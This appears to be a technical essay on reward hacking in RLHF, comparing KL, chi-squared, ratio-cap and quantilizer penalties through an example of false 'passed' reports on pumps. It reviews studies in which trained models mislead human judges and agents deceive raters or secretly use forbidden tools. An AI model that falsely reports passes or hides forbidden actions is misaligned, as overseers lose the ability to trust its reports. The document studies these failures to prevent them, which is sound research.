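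In the pump example, shared parameters could make false passes more or less common. The judge rewards "passed" on every pump that did pass, which might make the word more common on failed pumps too, even if no sample ever contained a false pass. But if the judge saw the test records for most failed pumps, its low scores for false passes there might also discourage them on pumps whose records it couldn't see. Both possibilities are extrapolations from a model whose answers were two digits long. Li and colleagues are also cautious in suggesting that sharing explains why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies exploits and others find that it only preserves them.

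### Studies with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice, and another of the same size to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

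Wen and colleagues used 250 questions from each task for the evaluation. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. To calculate the share of wrong outputs that the judges approved, the researchers used the questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly.

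| Task and reward | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy rose and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger increase.

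Later work casts serious doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. In the reading task, the reward model had scored arguments without access to the text they were about. The policy was given shortened passages, about 86–88% of which did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

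A policy in that position can still learn to sound convincing, even though it can't learn to give correct answers. The reading experiment therefore provides little evidence about RLHF as developers intend to run it. It is closer to the pump case, where the judge lacks the test record, except that the model in the pump case has the record, while the model in the reading experiment mostly lacked comparable information. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

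More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which take many actions before reporting on their work. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), the raters saw only part of what the agents did. The starting models already deceived the raters in two of the three tasks, role-playing and online shopping. Reinforcement learning for task success then raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three. In the third task, answering questions by searching, some agents also used forbidden tools without disclosing it.

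The paper's own training method brought deception close to zero in every task while improving true task success. In role-playing, the resulting agent always admitted its mistakes, even though the reward model gave those admissions low scores. Training capable agents therefore doesn't have to produce near-total deception, though it did when the reward depended on raters who couldn't see the relevant actions.

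### Which experiments measured the KL divergence

Few of these results can test the calculations about KL budgets, because the papers rarely report total KL, which those calculations use. Cohen and colleagues did control total KL, but their teacher model learned to say nothing rather than to make a false claim.

| Study | Behaviour | KL coefficient | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Lies that contradict the background information | 0.1 by default, varied down to 0.001 | Not reported |
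| Li and colleagues | Wrong answers that the program accepts | None in the main runs, raised to 0.3 in a separate test | Calculated in training, values not reported |
| Wen and colleagues | Wrong outputs that people approve | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues | Silence | None, because they used a fixed budget | 10 or 20 nats |

The KL coefficient β is a poor substitute for the measured divergence, because two policies trained with the same β can differ greatly in KL if one reward model has a larger scale or one run stops earlier. A measured KL averaged over all prompts would not be enough either, since it could come mostly from changes in style.

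To test this directly, researchers would first estimate how often the reference model tells each rewarded lie. They would then train policies at several values of β, measure total KL separately on the prompts where the lie is rewarded, and compare the deception rate with the highest rate that this KL permits. If the two were close, training would be producing deception with nearly the least KL possible. If the deception rate were far below the limit, most of the divergence would come from other changes, as probably happened when Cundy and Gleave weakened the penalty until every answer followed the same template.

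## Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so raising the rate of false passes from 0.1% to 50% takes only 2.76 nats, even though it makes a false pass 500 times as likely. Developers could instead penalize the ratio itself or cap it. They could also leave changes to the policy unpenalized and make the reward more conservative.

### Three measures of the same change

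The *chi-squared divergence* is the average ratio of policy probability to reference probability over the policy's own outputs, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

If the policy reports a false pass half the time, half of its outputs have a ratio of 500 and the rest a ratio of about 0.5. The average ratio is about 250, and the chi-squared divergence is one less, about 249. This is the minimum for any policy with 50% false passes. In general, raising an event's probability from p to q requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). For a rare event, this grows in proportion to 1/p, while KL divergence grows with ln(1/p). If the reference model wrote a false pass once in a million outputs instead of once in a thousand, reaching 50% would require a KL divergence of 6.21 nats, about twice as much,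 and a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, a thousand times as much.

The third measure is the largest ratio for any output. Capping it at 10 limits false passes to at most 1% of the time, whatever the judge rewards, which rules out the 50% policy.

The numbers 2.76, 249 and 500 are on different scales, so they don't show how much stricter one measure is than another. For a fairer comparison, we can set each limit just high enough for training to raise the probability of a kind of output from 10% under the reference to 100%. The table gives the highest rate of false passes that each limit allows.

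| Limit | Reference probability of one in 1,000 | Reference probability of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 2.30 nats | 43% | 20% |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Ratio of 10 | 1% | 0.001% |

The same percentages apply to rare true statements. If the reference model identifies the real cause of a pump's failure in one assessment in 1,000, the ratio cap keeps that diagnosis below 1%, even if the judge can verify it. If the reference model misreported nearly every failed test, the cap would keep honest reports rare. All three measures depend only on probabilities, so they treat the crucial claim like any other.

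### The best policy under a chi-squared penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from overfitting to an inaccurate reward model. It proposes changing one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) gives the optimum for a pure chi-squared penalty. The paper halves the chi-squared divergence, which makes it nearly equal to KL for small changes, so the same β has a similar meaning under both penalties.

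At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity r(y) − β(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1) must therefore be the same for every output that the policy still produces, which gives

$$\pi^*_{\chi}(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as likely. Under a KL penalty the factor exp(r/β) can reach 22,026.

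The earlier example with three kinds of assessment shows the effect. In that example, the report with a repair plan starts at 19.9% and the false pass at 0.1%.

| β | Repair plan, KL penalty | False pass, KL penalty | Repair plan, chi-squared penalty | False pass, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.9% | 4.4% | 59.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 56.4% | 42.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
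| 0.001 | practically 0% | practically 100% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

At β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty permits nearly all of the improvement in the honest reports and little of the increase in false ones, because the report with a plan was already fairly common. A repair plan that started at 0.1% would also have stayed rare. The penalty also stops limiting false reports if β is small enough. The false pass reaches 50% at about β = 0.001, a value some developers use as a KL coefficient.

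Theorists favour chi-squared partly because it limits how much an inaccurate reward can mislead training. If e(y) is the size of the reward's error on output y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \le \sqrt{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

For failed pumps, the judge's error is 1 on false passes and 0 otherwise, so the mean squared error under the reference is 0.001. At a chi-squared divergence of 249, the bound is 50%, which is the rate at which that policy fools the judge. The same inequality rules out catastrophic Goodhart if the reward has a finite variance under the reference. The policy in the earlier heavy-tailed example, which gained 15 units of useless reward at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

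Huang and colleagues also applied the idea to selection among samples. They prove that errors in the reward can make best-of-N steadily worse as N grows. Their alternative draws samples to estimate λ, then accepts each new output with a probability proportional to its factor in the formula. Extra samples therefore bring the result closer to the chi-squared optimum without pushing it past that point. In the simple pump case with β = 0.1, this method would return a false pass about 1.1% of the time for any large N, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's did not fall.

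The theory also shows why correct answers fare worse when the reference model rarely gives them. The guarantee compares the selected answers with those of any better policy, but it weakens as that policy's average probability ratio rises. A policy that always gives a correct answer whose reference probability is 0.001 has an average ratio of 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that no method with access only to the reference model and the flawed reward can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in every case.

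### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a definition of reward hacking and arrive at the chi-squared divergence. A proxy reward stands in for a true reward that developers can't fully specify. Their definition requires the two rewards to have a positive correlation, κ, over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

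A judge's reward can have a correlation close to 1 with the true reward and still be open to reward hacking. Suppose half of all pumps pass, and the judge gives 1 for any reported pass and 0 for any reported failure. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct report of a pass, 0 for a correct report of a failure and −1 for a false pass. Over the reference model's assessments, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.996. But the policy that maximizes the judge's reward always reports a pass, and the average true reward falls from about 0.5 to 0.

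To get a guarantee, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference. The proxy is then κ times the true reward plus √(1 − κ²) times an error that has no correlation with the true reward. The average error under the policy is at most √χ², so

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has risen. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy achieves this.

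The method works perfectly for the pump if we know κ. Misreporting half of the failed tests raises the judge's reward by 0.5 standard deviations but incurs a penalty of 1.0. The penalty is also twice the gain for any smaller increase in false passes, so the best policy under this objective leaves their rate at 0.1%. However, developers would have to estimate κ. A random audit of 1,000 assessments has a 61% chance of containing no false passes, in which case the correlation looks perfect and the recommended penalty is zero.

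### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and cars trained on it blocked the ramps onto a highway so that the traffic already there moved faster.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, it gave priority to saving money on insulin over health.
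- For a chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model and a larger one supplied the "true" reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared watered.

They compared KL with chi-squared, and penalties on single actions with penalties on the *occupancy measure*, which describes how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty.

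| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | – | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | – | 9.2 |
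| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |

Every penalty prevented the worst results. Switching from KL to chi-squared usually made little difference, except in the grid world. For the chatbot, chi-squared was ahead by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

Penalizing the situations a policy reached mattered more, especially in the diabetes simulator. A policy there could give slightly less insulin at each step, keeping each action close to the reference, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. An average over actions hides this drift much as an average over tokens hides one false word. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalties on situations and on actions are equivalent, so the chatbot column has no separate results for them. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold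 long conversations.

A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, weakens the practical case for the original method. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that the earlier experiments chose coefficients by looking at the true reward, which developers can't do. They also found that the original policies still entered situations that the reference policy rarely or never reached. The separate network that estimates the method's probability ratios had received too little training to detect how unusual those situations were.

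Liu and colleagues trained that network longer and optimized the policy against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. In the same five settings, this raised worst-case reward while true reward stayed competitive. They still describe rare and unseen events as an open problem. Developers can read a language model's probabilities directly, so they wouldn't need the extra network. However, a training run can penalize a rare falsehood only after sampling it.

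These alternatives have not replaced KL. Lambert observes that other penalties often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next, because developers use them to stabilize an experiment and then simplify the recipe.

### Capping the ratio with quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a method that enforces a ratio cap. It ranks the reference's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that if the fraction is f, no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference.

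The quantilizer is also the best policy under that cap. With a cap of 10, a policy gets the highest average score by multiplying the probabilities of the highest-scoring outputs by 10 until they add up to one, which happens after the top 10%. In the example with three kinds of assessment, the quantilizer produces 1% false passes and 99% honest reports with a repair plan. Developers could approximate it by scoring 1,000 samples and returning a random one from the top 100.

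If the cap stops any output from becoming more than 10 times as likely, expected harm of any kind can grow at most 10-fold, including kinds nobody has thought of. In the earlier example of a plant with 200 failed pumps a year, a 10% quantilizer would get at most two unsafe repairs approved a year on average, up from one every five years.

The bound assumes that the reward errs mainly by leaving out harms. Carey proves that if the reward can also leave out unlimited benefits, only copying the reference carries a guarantee. He tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, hopping and playing pinball. They beat systems trained to maximize the flawed reward in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only in hopping, with the quantilizer's fraction set to 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

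MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the caps multiply across decisions. If a quantilizer can make a choice up to ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, it can make a sequence of three such choices up to 1,000 times as likely.

### Limits on the worst token or on each claim

Long outputs create a problem for the stricter measures because probability ratios multiply along a text, while KL divergences add. Shifting 1,000 choices between two words from 50–50 to 56–44 is a slight change of style. It has about the same total KL as making a false pass certain, but its chi-squared divergence is about 1.6 million, compared with 999 for the false pass. A total chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage the change of style far more than a lie on every failed pump, and a cap of 10 on whole outputs would forbid the change of style.

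Developers could compute the chi-squared divergence at each token and add up the results. The sum is about 14 for the style change and 999 for a false pass that changes a single word. But a policy can reduce the sum by spreading the change over several tokens. If the false pass follows from three successive choices, each with a reference probability of 10%, the sum for making all three certain is 27. With thirty choices at 79% each, it is about 8. The KL divergence is about 7 nats for all three versions of the false pass.

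A limit on the worst token has the same weakness. A cap of 10 on the probability ratio at every token stops a policy from jumping straight to "passed" when the reference model would write it once in 1,000 times, but it doesn't stop the policy from making each of the three choices certain. PPO and GRPO already discourage large changes in single-token ratios, but they compare the policy with its version from before the latest updates, so small changes can accumulate.

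A limit on each claim would avoid this. For every failed pump, developers could sample assessments from both models and require that the policy report a pass at most 10 times as often as the reference. The limit would apply however the policy worded the claim or arrived at it. Unlike the minimal reward correction, this doesn't require anyone to know the test result, provided the reference model is usually honest about it.

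The drawback is that someone has to list the important claims in advance and generate the samples. If 300 assessments of one failed pump contain no false pass, developers can be about 95% confident that the false-pass rate for that pump is below 1%. Confirming a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million assessments with no false pass.

The experiments by Carey, Laidlaw and Liu did not test limits on the worst token or on single claims. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which works out the best possible tradeoff between reward and total KL, leaves even per-token KL to future work. The case for a per-claim limit therefore rests on the arithmetic, not on those results.

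### Making the reward more cautious

Developers can also lower rewards that may be too high. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first fit an ordinary reward model to human preferences. They then repeatedly select the outputs that the current reward model scores highest and train it to score them lower relative to typical outputs, while still predicting the recorded preferences. Finally, they train a policy with the resulting reward model and no KL penalty.

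On a standard summarization data set, selecting outputs with the more cautious reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Policies trained with PPO on that reward moved far from the starting distribution in KL and still performed well, generally matching or beating DPO and its chi-squared version. This is good evidence that outputs can be good despite a large KL divergence, and that a better reward can allow changes that a strict penalty would prevent. The tests covered summaries and film reviews and did not test honesty.

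This kind of caution would help little with the pump if the raters prefer the false pass. A reward model that predicts their choices has to score the false pass higher, and Xu and colleagues penalize departures from those choices. If the data contain no false passes, caution could lower the score of a false pass, but it could equally lower the score of a rare correct diagnosis.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N by subtracting a penalty from each answer's score, small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. A false pass that differs from an ordinary assessment by one word may not look unusual, so its penalty may be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines another hedge in models that control robots, which is to spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates so that one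 overestimated score doesn't decide it. That helps when errors are isolated, but the judge scores every false pass too high.

Other methods look for disagreement between reward models. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators with *GARDO*, which applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples that the main reward model ranks highest relative to two others. They report that this is enough to prevent reward hacking and leaves the policy free to improve elsewhere. Liu and colleagues got only limited gains from combining several reward models in their chatbot test. For the pump, several judges who all lack the test record would probably agree that the false pass looks good, so a penalty triggered by disagreement would not apply.
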